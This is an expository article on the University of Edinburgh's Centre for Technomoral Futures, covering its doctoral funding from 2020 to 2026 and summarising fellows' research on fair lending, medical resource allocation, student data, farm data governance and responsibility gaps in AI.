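# Fellows and doctoral researchers of the Centre for Technomoral Futures: their research and careers

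## How the doctoral and research posts were set up, 2020 to 2026

The Centre for Technomoral Futures at the University of Edinburgh studies the ethics of artificial intelligence and other technologies that depend on large amounts of data. It opened in August 2020 as part of the Edinburgh Futures Institute, the university's home for interdisciplinary research and teaching. Its founding director, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, had moved to Scotland that February from Santa Clara University in California. The centre has funded doctoral students, whom it calls PhD fellows, from the start. It has also hosted a smaller number of researchers who already hold doctorates.

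"Technomoral" means joining technical and moral knowledge. The Edinburgh Futures Institute argued in *EFI launches Centre for Technomoral Futures* that universities usually develop the two separately, while anyone who designs or governs a complex social system needs both. Vallor made a similar complaint in *Towards a technomoral future*, a 2022 University of Edinburgh profile, saying people commonly assume that technical experts don't especially need moral knowledge and that moral knowledge doesn't draw on technical expertise. On this view, a philosopher who writes about credit scoring should know how the scoring model works, and the engineer who builds the model should be able to say whom it might wrong.

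One of the centre's subjects is data justice, the study of who gains, who loses and who has a say when organisations collect and use data about people. It covers more than privacy. If a hospital lawfully sold its patients' records with the names removed, a researcher in data justice would still ask who kept the money and whether the patients had a say in the sale. *Centre for Technomoral Futures, University of Edinburgh*, an entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national directory of research centres, places data justice within the ethics and politics of data. The centre's other areas are the ethics of algorithms, the ethics of human-machine interaction, and the effects of new technologies on human identity and health.

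### The gift and the first studentships

Baillie Gifford, a global investment firm, pledged £5m to the university for research on the ethics of data and AI. According to Data-Driven Innovation's *£5m gift supports bid to ensure digital benefits work for all*, the pledge covered a professorial chair, a senior research fellowship, an annual lecture and up to 18 PhD students over a decade. Vallor took the chair. Data-Driven Innovation's *Ethics of data and AI are focus of key appointment* listed supervising a cohort of doctoral students among the professor's duties.

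The institute advertised the first five studentships in the spring of 2020, some months before the centre existed. Applications closed on 15 May, and the students started in September, during the pandemic. The institute had already awarded five projects to pairs of supervisors, and each pair then looked for a student, so applicants did not choose their own subjects. The projects dealt with education, agriculture, health care, social robotics and credit.

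The credit project shows how the arrangement worked. Galina Andreeva of the Business School and Michael Rovatsos of the School of Informatics wanted a student to work on fair and ethical lending decisions, which involves both banking and machine learning. The student would have a supervisor in each field but take an ordinary doctorate where the lead supervisor worked. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's accounts differ slightly on which unit awards the degree. Its call for applicants, *EFI / Baillie Gifford PhD Programme*, names the lead supervisor's College, one of the university's three large divisions, while *EFI announces PhD studentships funded by investment firm Baillie Gifford* names the School, a smaller unit inside a College. Either way, the centre awards no doctorates, so a fellow has to meet the standards of a single established discipline even though the centre aims to combine disciplines.

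The centre also brings its students together as a cohort. The first five were to meet for shared activities and learn to use one another's vocabulary and methods, with Vallor as a mentor to all of them. Vallor told the University of Edinburgh that some of the fellows had written papers together by 2022. They had no shared workplace until 2023-24, when the institute opened its building in the city's former Royal Infirmary and the centre got its own space there.

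For September 2021, the centre offered three more four-year studentships, but this time applicants had to propose their own topics. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *EFI Announces Funded PhDs in AI and Data Ethics* asked each applicant for a problem in AI or data ethics that would need the methods of more than one discipline. All three students would begin in the Department of Philosophy, with Vallor as primary supervisor and a wider team advising them. The 2020 scheme would have better suited someone who wanted a doctorate in medicine or agriculture, because it gave applicants more choice of department.

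One more PhD place for 2021 was attached to a £3.2m project on the governance and regulation of "trustworthy autonomous systems", meaning machines and software that act or decide on their own, such as voice assistants and aircraft autopilots. The project was part of a programme run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in Britain. Subramanian Ramamoorthy of the School of Informatics led the project, with researchers from six universities, and Vallor was a co-investigator. Baillie Gifford, not UKRI, would pay for the student, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *EFI to fund PhD studentship for £3.2m project on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Vallor and Ramamoorthy would supervise.

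The student who took this place joined an existing team, but the brief was narrow and the project had largely fixed the question. The student had to help find out which legal, ethical and computational factors developers and regulators must take into account, and then help build a framework connecting the different senses in which somebody can be responsible for a system. A programmer may have caused a failure, for instance, without being legally liable for it.

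### Shared funding, and the terms of 2020 and 2025

In 2023-24 the centre began to share the cost of some doctoral places with other funders. It calls the holders matching fellows. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *2023-2024 Year in Review* lists the first four, Elisa Cardamone, Han-Ju (Emma) Yang, Iñaki Goñi and Yiping Cao, but does not identify the other funders or give each funder's share of the cost.

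The centre returned to a full Baillie Gifford studentship in 2025, with a place in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The supervisor set the field, and applicants wrote a proposal of up to two pages within it. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *PhD Studentship Opportunity* named Zeerak Talat of the School of Informatics as supervisor, with a second supervisor still to be confirmed. The 2021 round had placed its students in a philosophy department, but this one required good Python and a grasp of the mathematics of machine learning. Applicants also needed some experience of assessing the ethics of language technology, and knowledge of media theory or the philosophy of technology was "highly desirable".

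The University of Edinburgh's *PhD studentship in ethical implications of natural language processing* (2025) gives enough detail to compare its terms with those the Edinburgh Futures Institute offered five years earlier.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 5 | 1 |
| Length of funding | 4 years | 4 years |
| Stipend per year | about £15,245 | £20,780 |
| Research budget per year | £2,000 | £2,000 |
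| Tuition fees | covered | covered: £4,786 a year for home students (2024/25 rate), £31,500 for overseas students |

The stipend rose by 36 per cent, in line with the national scale. The 2020 call promised the UKRI rate, and £20,780 was the UKRI minimum for 2025/26, so the rise is little evidence of generosity by the centre or its donor. The research budget, which pays for things like travel and fieldwork, did not change, so it fell from 13 per cent of the stipend in 2020 to a little under 10 per cent in 2025.

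If the 2025 figures stayed flat for four years, a student on home fees would cost about £110,000 and a student on overseas fees about £217,000. Eighteen students, the most the original pledge allowed for, would therefore cost between £2m and £3.9m, out of a £5m gift that also had to support a professor and a senior fellow. The true total is lower because the earlier places cost less. Still, overseas applicants were eligible in every advertised round, which would have made sharing the cost attractive.

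### Who else works there

A PhD fellow is a doctoral student whom the centre funds wholly or partly. People connected with the centre hold several other titles, which differ a good deal in pay, job security and how closely they tie the holder to the centre.

A postdoctoral researcher has finished a doctorate and holds a research job, usually for a fixed period. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures* lists the philosopher Fabio Tollon, who arrived in 2023-24, as a postdoctoral researcher.

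A Chancellor's Fellow has more job security, because the post can lead to a permanent contract. The university uses these fellowships to recruit academics early in their careers. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Chancellor's Fellow, Centre for Technomoral Futures*, the post it advertised in October 2020 ran for five years, with a review at the end of the third. A fellow who passed the review could expect to move to an open-ended contract in research and teaching. The fellow would belong primarily to the Department of Philosophy and work with the centre from there. Atoosa Kasirzadeh joined the centre as a Chancellor's Fellow in January 2022, and Talat did so in November 2024.

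Affiliates are the largest group, and the centre does not fund them. They are university staff, or doctoral students with funding from elsewhere, who want to work with others on the ethics of AI. The centre launched the affiliate scheme in 2023, and about 50 people from all three Colleges had joined by the end of the scheme's first year. The centre's *Our Affiliates* lists a professor of numerical analysis, a reader in human rights law and a doctoral student who studies robotic surgery, among others.

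In *Our Affiliate Programme*, the Centre for Technomoral Futures asks affiliates only to attend one reading group or work-in-progress session each semester and to contribute to one other activity a year, such as a workshop or a blog post. In return they can present unfinished research to the fellows and staff, join collaborative projects and teach. Even with this small commitment, the programme matters to the PhD fellows because it gives a cohort of a few students spread over several schools a much larger pool of people who can comment on a draft.

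Visiting fellows come from other universities through the Edinburgh Futures Institute's scheme, which took its first fellows in 2024-25. Two of them joined the centre's research community during their stay, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *EFI Visiting Fellows for 2024-2025*. Anissa Tanweer, an ethnographer of data science at the University of Washington, stayed from September 2024 to February 2025. Audrey Borowski, a research fellow on a project shared by Bonn and Cambridge, came in the spring of 2025.

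### Numbers, leadership and money

The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Our PhD Fellows* lists 21 people, but not all of them are current students. Savina Kim is listed, although Kim had finished the doctorate and taken a job at the bank UBS by the time of the 2023-24 review. Jamie Webb and Joe Noteboom are also listed, although an older version, the centre's *PhD Fellows*, labelled each of them as both a fellow and an alumnus. The newer list has no entry for the 2020 social robotics project, which the centre had also set out to fund.

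The rounds described above offered 14 places: five in 2020, three in 2021, the one on autonomous systems, four matching fellowships and the 2025 studentship. Even if the centre filled all of them, at least seven of the 21 fellows on its list must have come by another route. The total of 21 does not show that the programme exceeded the donor's ceiling of 18, because the list includes people whom Baillie Gifford's money supports only in part.

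Vallor now runs the centre with Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science who works on machine learning. Sullivan came from Utrecht University in August 2025 as Co-Director, and the centre's *Our Team* page gives Vallor the same title. Gina Helfrich has managed operations since 2022.

At the launch, the Edinburgh Futures Institute described Baillie Gifford's support as a ten-year gift, which would end in 2030 if the ten years run from 2020. The institute now calls it an "initial gift", which suggests that the centre expects or hopes for further funding, but the institute does not identify any.

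Other money has come from research grants to the directors. Vallor won one for a 30-month project on responsibility for autonomous systems, which started in January 2022. The Centre for Technomoral Futures lists the grant as £690,000 and the University of Edinburgh as just over £559,000. The larger figure may be the project's full cost, of which British research councils normally pay about 80 per cent. Vallor and Ewa Luger also direct a £3.5m national programme on responsible AI for the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Both grants pay for particular projects, and neither is a general fund for doctoral students.

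Emily Sullivan's €1.5m grant from the European Research Council pays for a doctoral place. It funds a project on machine learning in science and society, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Philosophy of Machine Learning Expert, Dr Emily Sullivan, to join the Centre*. The University of Edinburgh's *PhD position in AI Ethics and Philosophy of Science* offered a four-year studentship on the project from September 2026, at the UKRI minimum stipend, with membership of both the philosophy department and the centre. Two postdoctoral posts were to follow. The grant sets the student's subject, which is whether ideas from ethics and political philosophy can improve philosophers of science's account of models, especially models that predict things about people, such as who is likely to commit benefit fraud.

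## The first five doctoral projects, 2020 to 2024

The five students who started in September 2020 worked on lending, health care, universities, farming and sex robots. Savina Kim, who took the lending project, had studied economics and cognitive science at Yale and neural computation in Zurich. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' profile *Savina Kim* also mentions a job as an investment banking analyst in New York and research on trustworthy machine learning at IBM.

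### Savina Kim on fair lending

Kim's field was algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups or individuals unequally, and of how to measure this. Measuring it is harder than it sounds, because "equally" has several reasonable meanings. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Models in Credit*, used three:

- **Independence:** the lender approves the same share of each group.
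- **Separation:** among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default.
- **Sufficiency:** among people the lender approves, the same share of each group goes on to repay.

If two groups repay at different rates, a lender generally can't satisfy all three fairness criteria, so someone has to choose among them. Kim and colleagues chose separation for their main test. This criterion reflects the applicant's interests because it accounts for people who would have repaid but were refused a loan.

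They also had to decide which groups to compare. Intersectional discrimination harms people with a particular combination of characteristics, and checking one characteristic at a time can miss it. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described the problem in 1989, using employment cases that Black women had brought and often lost. The courts compared their treatment with that of Black men or white women, neither of whom faced both racial and sex discrimination.

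For example, a lender that approves 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women satisfies independence by gender. But if 20 of the women are single mothers, it could approve 8 of them (40%) and 52 of the other 80 women (65%), a gap of 25 percentage points.

#### What bank records give away

Whether a lender can avoid discrimination by leaving sex out of its model depends on how much the other data reveals about applicants' sex. Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023) examined this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged*, using data from Open Banking, the British system that lets customers share their bank transactions with other companies. The data came from a lender offering small loans, typically £500 to £1,000, mainly to public sector workers. It covered about 100,000 applicants, 74 per cent of them women, and more than 180 million transactions.

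The researchers turned these records into measures of behaviour, such as how irregularly a person spends, and into six indicators related to financial vulnerability. By these indicators, 67 per cent of the applicants were overdrawn at some point in most months, and 48 per cent would have struggled with an unexpected £100 bill in most months. The researchers then trained three types of model to predict both the indicators and personal characteristics. One was logistic regression, the credit industry's standard method. The other two, random forest and XGBoost, are machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees.

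XGBoost scored 0.917 at predicting sex, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given a random woman and a random man, it would rank the woman as more likely to be female about 92 times in 100. Logistic regression, an older method, scored 0.832, so it could also pick up much of the pattern. Kim and colleagues concluded that leaving out protected characteristics no longer protects people.

The conclusion seems right, though some of the scores need careful interpretation. The strongest predictor of sex was whether the applicant had a child, which carried 61 per cent of the weight in the model. The researchers had inferred parenthood from child benefit payments, and any lender that reads the transactions can do the same without a predictive model. The model that predicted parenthood, also with a score of 0.917, relied most heavily on sex, so its score probably overstates how well a lender that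 had excluded sex from its data could predict parenthood.

The researchers also sorted applicants into five clusters by their finances, without using sex. The largest cluster contained 29 per cent of applicants. Nearly all of them were female, and benefits made up 28 per cent of their income on average. They earned about £1,300 a month in salary, against £1,825 in the most financially secure cluster, but the two clusters' disposable incomes were close, at £824 and £878. A lender that looked only at salaries could therefore turn away many women with children who had nearly as much money to spare.

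A bank could use this kind of profiling to spot customers heading for financial trouble and help them early, while a predatory lender could use it to find people likely to accept a bad loan. The study can't show how often either happens. It covers one unusual lender and reports associations, not causes. The loans were also too recent for the researchers to see who repaid.

The paper was still a working paper in December 2025. Slides from that month, *The double-edged sword of Big Data and AI for the disadvantaged* (Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos, 2025), add a simulated lender that accepts the 20 per cent of applicants who look safest, for instance those least likely to have a direct debit returned unpaid. Acceptance rates differed substantially between protected groups. According to the slides, this might be legal. Direct discrimination, such as using sex as an input, is illegal, but indirect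 discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage, can be lawful if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The researchers want regulators to say how large a disparity is acceptable and how a lender should monitor it without collecting the protected characteristics.

#### Who loses when characteristics combine

*Fair Models in Credit* used repayment records, which the British study lacked. The records came from a company that made loans of up to €700 in Spain between 2013 and 2019, and covered 129,457 borrowers. Kim and colleagues cut 3,123 pieces of information about each borrower down to 376 and trained XGBoost to predict who would repay. They kept sex, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children out of the model, then used them to check its decisions.

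To measure separation, they compared two groups' approval rates among people who repaid, did the same among people who defaulted, and averaged the two gaps. They counted an average gap of up to 0.10, or ten percentage points, as fair. A minus sign in the table means the first group did worse.

| Groups compared | Gap | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.009 | yes |
| Under-25s and older borrowers | 0.006 | yes |
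| Borrowers with 1–2 children and with none | −0.004 | yes |
| Single parents and everyone else | −0.026 | yes |
| Among under-25s: 1–2 children and none | −0.140 | no |
| Among under-25s: single parents and others | −0.121 | no |
| Among married people: under-25s and older borrowers | −0.151 | no |
| Among women: single parents and others | −0.063 | yes |

Every characteristic passed when the researchers checked it alone, but six of the 40 comparisons that combined two characteristics failed. Five of those six involved borrowers under 25. Gender mattered much less than one might expect. Single mothers, who lost out in the invented example, did somewhat worse than other women here but stayed within the limit. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because microlenders often aim to serve women whom banks have neglected, but they did not test that explanation.

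Young parents' lower repayment rate seriously complicates reading these gaps as discrimination. Only 52 per cent of borrowers under 25 with one or two children repaid, against about 65 per cent of all borrowers. An imperfect but well-calibrated model will tend to give members of such a group lower scores, including those who would have repaid. The model may therefore have estimated young parents' average risk correctly and still have failed the separation test. Young parents who would have repaid lose out either way, and whether that is unfair depends on how much one thinks a lender owes them. The researchers' figures for combined characteristics cover only separation. Sufficiency figures would help to show whether the model had also got the group's risk wrong.

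The data also include only people who had received a loan, so the study can't show how the model would treat people the company had rejected.

When Kim and colleagues used only application forms and credit bureau records, the traditional sources, the gap in approval rates between divorced and married borrowers in Spain was 0.121, which is outside the limit. Adding bank transactions reduced it to about 0.08. The same sort of data revealed people's sex in the British study, but banning its use might hurt some of the people the ban was meant to protect.

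Kim's thesis, *Double-edged sword of AI & big data* (2024), combined the two studies with a review of 40 years of research on fairness in credit. It criticises researchers who treat fairness as a purely technical problem and ignore the industry where a model operates. The Spanish results partly support that criticism, since no formula can decide whether a lender should favour separation or sufficiency. Kim was the first of the fully funded fellows to finish and, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures, was working as a Trustworthy AI Specialist at UBS in Switzerland by 2024.

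### Jamie Webb on scarce health care

Jamie Webb studied the ethics of using machine learning to help decide who gets scarce treatment, such as vaccines, ventilators and organs, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Jamie's Journey*. A patient who needs a ventilator during a shortage may have no alternative. Webb combined philosophical analysis with interviews to recommend how such machine learning systems should be designed.

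Bioethicists had already debated whether patients can give informed consent when a "black box", a model whose workings nobody can fully explain, diagnoses them or recommends a treatment. In *Machine learning, healthcare resource allocation, and patient consent* (2024), Webb argues that they had paid too little attention to models that help decide who gets a treatment. Nobody asks patients to agree to their place in a queue, so Webb first works out where consent does matter in allocation. Webb then considers the arguments for telling patients that a model was involved, and finally examines how different forms of opacity could prevent a patient from properly consenting to a clinical decision.

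In a hypothetical case, a model that allocates donated kidneys matches a patient with one of middling quality. The patient can accept it or wait. A sensible choice depends partly on the chance of a better offer, and a surgeon who can't explain why the model chose this match may not be able to say much about the next one. The patient could fully understand the operation and still lack information that matters to the decision.

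*"Just" accuracy?* (2022), which came out before Webb's paper, raises an objection to opaque allocation that doesn't depend on consent. It argues that a fair procedure for allocating medical resources has to be explainable. If so, telling patients about the model isn't enough, because a fully informed patient could still lose a bed for reasons that nobody can give. The paper nevertheless accepts that a highly accurate opaque system may be justifiable in some circumstances. It recommends finding out what the public thinks, and notes that there was very little evidence on this. Even strong public support wouldn't solve Webb's problem, because it wouldn't give the patient with the kidney offer any more information.

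Webb also co-wrote *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), which discusses a case much like the hidden clues in Kim's bank data. Hospitals in the United States used software from Optum to pick out patients who needed extra care. The software treated past health spending as a sign of need, so it consistently gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, even without any data on race. The paper points out that trust in such a system differs from a patient's trust in a doctor, because many people and institutions contribute to the result.

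Webb also co-wrote a paper on artificial moral advisors, software meant to help people make ethical decisions. Webb has since taken up the Oxford post planned in 2024. The University of Oxford's *Jamie Webb* page lists Webb as a postdoctoral researcher at its Ethox Centre, working on the ethics of infectious disease in a collaboration with Johns Hopkins University. Webb's papers from 2026 are about vigilance in public health and tools that predict suicide risk.

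### Joe Noteboom on student data

When students enrol each year, they agree to their university's use of their data. Joe Noteboom wanted to know what that agreement means. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The University of Data* lists Karen Gregory, from sociology, and Jen Ross, from education, as the project's supervisors.

For *Everyday datafication and higher education*, Noteboom (2024) did research at one large Scottish university. "Datafication" means turning people's lives into data that organisations can analyse and profit from. Noteboom ran five workshops between May 2022 and April 2023, in which a total of 22 students walked around the university, mapped its digital systems and discussed what it did with their data. Fourteen of them then gave interviews of 40 to 90 minutes.

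None of the students remembered reading the university's privacy statement. They blamed its length and legal language, and one said students were generally in "blissful ignorance". They knew much more about technology companies, and some rejected cookies or avoided certain apps. Refusing was harder at university. One student saw no point in having an opinion about an outside company's platform because the reading for a course was available only there.

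Many students wanted the university to do more with their data, such as improving timetables and providing information about free study spaces. One, who had wandered between buildings trying to get in with a student card, complained, "They have all this data about me, and I can't even find a bathroom." But students also disliked feeling watched, and some thought a dashboard comparing them with their classmates would cause stress or shame.

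Most students trusted the university, though without much enthusiasm, and several said the long run of staff strikes had made them trust it less. Noteboom thinks they are more resigned than trusting, and put up with data collection because they can't do much about it. The paper's remedy is participatory data governance, in which students help decide what data the university collects and how it uses it.

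The interviews support the diagnosis better than the remedy. Students said they lacked control, and some wanted finer choices about consent. But they also said most students find the subject boring, which is a problem for any scheme that needs students to attend meetings. Noteboom could reply that people lose interest in things they can't change, and that real influence would bring some of that interest back, but the study didn't test this. Its participants were volunteers, and the workshops were meant to make them think harder about data, so by the time of their interviews they were probably more concerned than the average student.

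Noteboom passed the final oral examination and became a Senior Learning Technology and Design Adviser at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Joe's Journey*. Lancaster University's *Dr Joe Noteboom* now lists Noteboom as a Lecturer in Technology Enhanced Learning, with recent work that includes a talk on how students respond to generative AI.

### Aditya Singh on farm data

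Aditya Singh, a lawyer by training, studied shared control of data in farming. The Centre's *A Data Ethics Framework for Agriculture* describes a comparison of models of collective governance that considers who holds power, who is left out and the implications for the response to climate change. A single farmer has little bargaining power with a company that collects data from thousands of farms, but farmers might have more if they pooled their data and set joint terms for its use.

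Singh appears to have published little about agriculture. The closest work is a co-authored 2023 paper on the Global South, summarised on the IT for Change page *Aditya Singh*. The paper argues that data policy there should draw on decentralised governance and recognise that communities, as well as individuals, have a role in decisions about data. It makes a general case for collective control but leaves open practical questions that a farming study could answer, such as what happens when members of a community disagree.

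Singh has mostly worked in policy organisations, including the Open Data Institute, where Singh researched the economic impact of bodies that look after data. Singh is now a Senior Policy Analyst at Open Future, according to its page *Aditya Singh*. The page describes the doctoral research on farming and food but doesn't list a completed doctorate among Singh's degrees.

### Denisea Fernandez on sex robots

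Denisea Fernandez came to Edinburgh with a master's degree in philosophy from Tilburg University in the Netherlands. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Denisea Fernandez*, Fernandez's research drew on sociology and philosophy to study the attitudes towards women that shape the design of current sex robots, and the wider ethical implications of those designs. A designer's choices about how a robot looks and responds to its owner may reflect ideas of what women are or should be.

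Fernandez doesn't seem to have published a thesis or paper from the project, so its findings and arguments are unknown. The Centre for Technomoral Futures lists Fernandez as being there from 2020 to 2023, a year less than the studentship's full term, and its profile of Fernandez doesn't mention a later job.

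## Responsibility, moral judgement and measurement: research from 2021

The doctoral students who joined in 2021 included Bhargavi Ganesh, Yuxin Liu and Alexander Mussgnug. Ganesh worked on responsibility gaps, as did several other researchers connected with the centre. A responsibility gap arises when no person seems to be properly answerable for a harm involving an automated system.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) describe a patient who uploads lab results to an automated system, gets the wrong diagnosis and ends up permanently disabled. A medical professional on a team with engineers and data scientists occasionally checks samples of the system's results, but nobody on the team has met the patient. If a doctor had made the same mistake, the patient would know whom to confront, even if the doctor couldn't explain it. Here the patient doesn't know, and the people on the team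 may not think it is their job to answer for the mistake.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias argued that engineers can't fully predict what a machine that learns from experience will do, so blaming them for its mistakes would be unfair, and the machine can't bear blame itself. A hospital could be held responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine, but if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the doctors it replaces, the hospital had a good reason to use it. A patient disabled by one of those mistakes would still have nobody to confront.

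### Bhargavi Ganesh on governing AI

Ganesh came to Edinburgh with a master's degree in computing and public policy from Chicago and did a doctorate in informatics under Stuart Anderson and Vallor. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Who's Responsible Anyway?*, Ganesh treats governance as a kind of innovation, which people have to design, test and revise like any other.

The early evidence came from steamboats, whose boiler explosions killed many people in nineteenth-century America. Congress passed a law in 1838 aimed mainly at negligent captains and operators, but it achieved little. An 1852 law dealt with the engineering instead, through licences and boiler inspections, according to *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, a short history on a maritime forum.

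Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor used this history in *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It*, which won a best paper award at the We Robot conference in 2022. They object to the idea that AI is so new that only unprecedented measures could govern it. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference* summarises the lessons they draw. AI needs independent government auditors, and licensing may help. Regulation takes trial and error, because people keep changing both the technology and how they use it. Countries can also copy one another. American efforts inspired Britain's steamboat law, and the United States took engineering standards and penalties for inspectors from Britain and France.

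Others have read the same history differently. The James Madison Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, sees a successful American habit of deploying a technology first and then dealing with proven harms. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on AI regulation, lists the steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harms. This criticism has some merit, since the steamboat *Sultana* blew up in 1865, 13 years after the stricter law, and more than 1,100 people died. Congress was able to learn from a bad law but took 14 years to replace it, which may be too slow if AI spreads faster than steamboats did.

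The analogy has other weaknesses. Ganesh and the other researchers accept that AI will need new approaches to avoid perverse market incentives and worsening imbalances of power. I think detection is a bigger difference, since everyone on the river notices when a boiler explodes, but a young parent may never find out that a credit model wrongly turned them down. An inspector can also test a boiler against a standard that holds on any river, but a diagnostic tool that works in one hospital may do worse on another hospital's patients.

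Vallor and Ganesh gave the history a philosophical basis in a 2023 chapter, *Artificial intelligence and the imperative of responsibility*. As Ganesh's *Publications* page summarises it, they see responsibility as a practice of care, in which people who hold power respond to those who are vulnerable to it, rather than as a fact about someone that others discover. They argue that past responsibility gaps created pressure to invent new responsible roles. On this view, the team behind the wrong diagnosis should give someone the job of answering to patients, rather than spend long asking which member was already responsible. The argument leaves open who should pay for such jobs and what happens when nobody wants them, and Ganesh ran into both problems in the next study.

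#### Who checks the tools in radiology

Radiology is a good place to look for responsibility gaps because hospitals already have many radiology AI tools to choose from. By February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,016 AI devices, 778 of them for radiology, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025).

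*The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) reports on interviews with 22 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. Eight were radiologists, eight were medical physicists or clinical scientists, three were researchers, two came from industry and one was a former regulator. Ganesh interviewed each for 45 to 60 minutes between March 2024 and March 2025. Fifteen had helped to govern AI in their own hospital, a professional society or both.

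Almost all of them thought the clinician who used a tool bore final responsibility for what happened to the patient. Some cited the law, others cited their duty to patients, and some pointed out that the companies selling the tools wouldn't accept responsibility. One clinical scientist thought nobody should be responsible if everyone had done their best in good faith.

They agreed much less about who should check that a tool keeps working after a hospital has installed it. Some wanted each department to do it, while others preferred the NHS or an independent body. One American radiologist's hospital lacked the resources to check and trusted the vendor's figures. A British participant said that getting a tool approved took so much work that later monitoring became "an afterthought". In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate blame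 for a past harm from the duty to prevent a future one. In radiology the gap seems to be mostly in prevention, since the clinicians had already accepted the blame.

The clinicians may have accepted too much responsibility. Ganesh and colleagues worry that clinicians will end up in a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. AI can also create unplanned work. A British radiologist described a case in which a tool flagged a brain haemorrhage and the radiologist on duty disagreed. The treating physician had seen the AI result and insisted on a second opinion, so the on-duty radiologist had to call a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night.

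Much of the governance depended on volunteers. Clinicians set up committees because they thought someone should, and some hospitals used medical students or trainee doctors for the testing. The committees saw their role differently. Some acted as gatekeepers, while a member of another said it rarely refused anything because colleagues would find a way around a refusal. Knowledge also varied. One radiologist had installed several tools believing that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, meant they would work on the hospital's own patients.

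Ganesh and colleagues found similar variety in both countries, but the two groups are hard to compare. All but one of the American clinicians and researchers worked at academic medical centres, which tend to have money and expertise, while most of the British ones worked elsewhere. The study also included no staff from the poorest hospitals, where the checks are probably weakest. Its suggested remedies include grants for such hospitals, better training and central monitoring. These would all add costs, though hospitals often buy AI to save money.

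Ganesh also interned for six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. Ganesh's *About Me* page dates the doctorate to 2021–2026 and lists a new post as a postdoctoral scholar in the Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

### The Making Systems Answer project

Vallor's grant on responsibility for autonomous systems paid for a project called Making Systems Answer. The University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy professor awarded EPSRC UKRI grant* lists researchers from philosophy, informatics and biomedical ethics, with partners including the NHS AI Lab. The project was meant to make autonomous systems, and the people and organisations behind them, more answerable to those who rely on them.

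Answering for something can involve more than explaining it. Vallor and Vierkant point out that you aren't to blame if you borrow a friend's car and a passing driver scrapes it. But you still owe your friend an account of what happened and perhaps some help with the police report. Similarly, somebody could owe the disabled patient an apology, a remedy or a change in procedure even if nobody could have foreseen the error.

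Vallor and Vierkant use this idea to reject Matthias's diagnosis. People often don't know why they acted as they did, and psychologists have found that we sometimes make up our reasons afterwards, but we still hold one another responsible. They argue that a lack of knowledge or control therefore can't be what makes AI special. They think holding people responsible is justified because it trains them. Being responsible is a skill, like mountain biking, and we keep it up partly because other people's anger and disappointment affect us. Software isn't affected in this way. The people who make and run it could be, but large organisations divide up the work so that none of them has to face the person harmed. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, and Harry Weir-McAndrew began a doctorate on it at the centre in 2024.

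To test the claim, they imagine a medic who invented, built and runs the diagnostic system alone. This medic understands the error no better than the team did, yet clearly must answer for it. I don't think the example quite shows that control is irrelevant, because the inventor can withdraw the system and a single member of the team probably can't. Their example of an airline's desk agent also suggests that control matters. The agent has to face a stranded passenger, but software has made all the decisions and the agent can't change them. Exposing the agent to the passenger's anger does no good, apparently because the agent controls nothing.

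Louise Hatherall completed a doctorate in law at Bristol in 2021 and joined the project as a postdoctoral fellow in 2022, studying what people want from an answer. *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 preliminary conversations, 13 interviews and four focus groups of eight people each, covering health, finance, government and the general public. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Past Affiliates* page lists Hatherall as a former affiliate.

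Their early findings suggest that people want to know how a system works, why it reached a result and who else relies on it. A patient, for instance, might ask whether the clinician uses it often. When little was at stake, people would accept answers from the software itself, provided the answers were short and accurate and people could ask further questions. The team also outlined a "mediator", a program that would connect users with the people and organisations able to answer them. It could help the patient with the wrong diagnosis, but only if it connected them with someone who had power; otherwise it would be much like the airline's app.

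The project's *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (January 2025) reports that answerability helps in some contexts and that people often want answers about what a system will do in future. Members of the public and professionals also disagreed about what counts as harm. This complicates the proposal, because an organisation that doesn't recognise a harm is unlikely to think it has anything to answer for.

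### Fabio Tollon on an older dispute

Fabio Tollon joined the centre as a postdoctoral researcher on Bridging Responsible AI Divides, the national programme that Vallor and Luger direct. Tollon had already argued that AI's threat to responsibility was overstated. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2023) defends taking an "objective attitude" to AI systems, which means treating them as things to manage rather than people to resent. On this view, AI doesn't undermine the way we ascribe responsibility.

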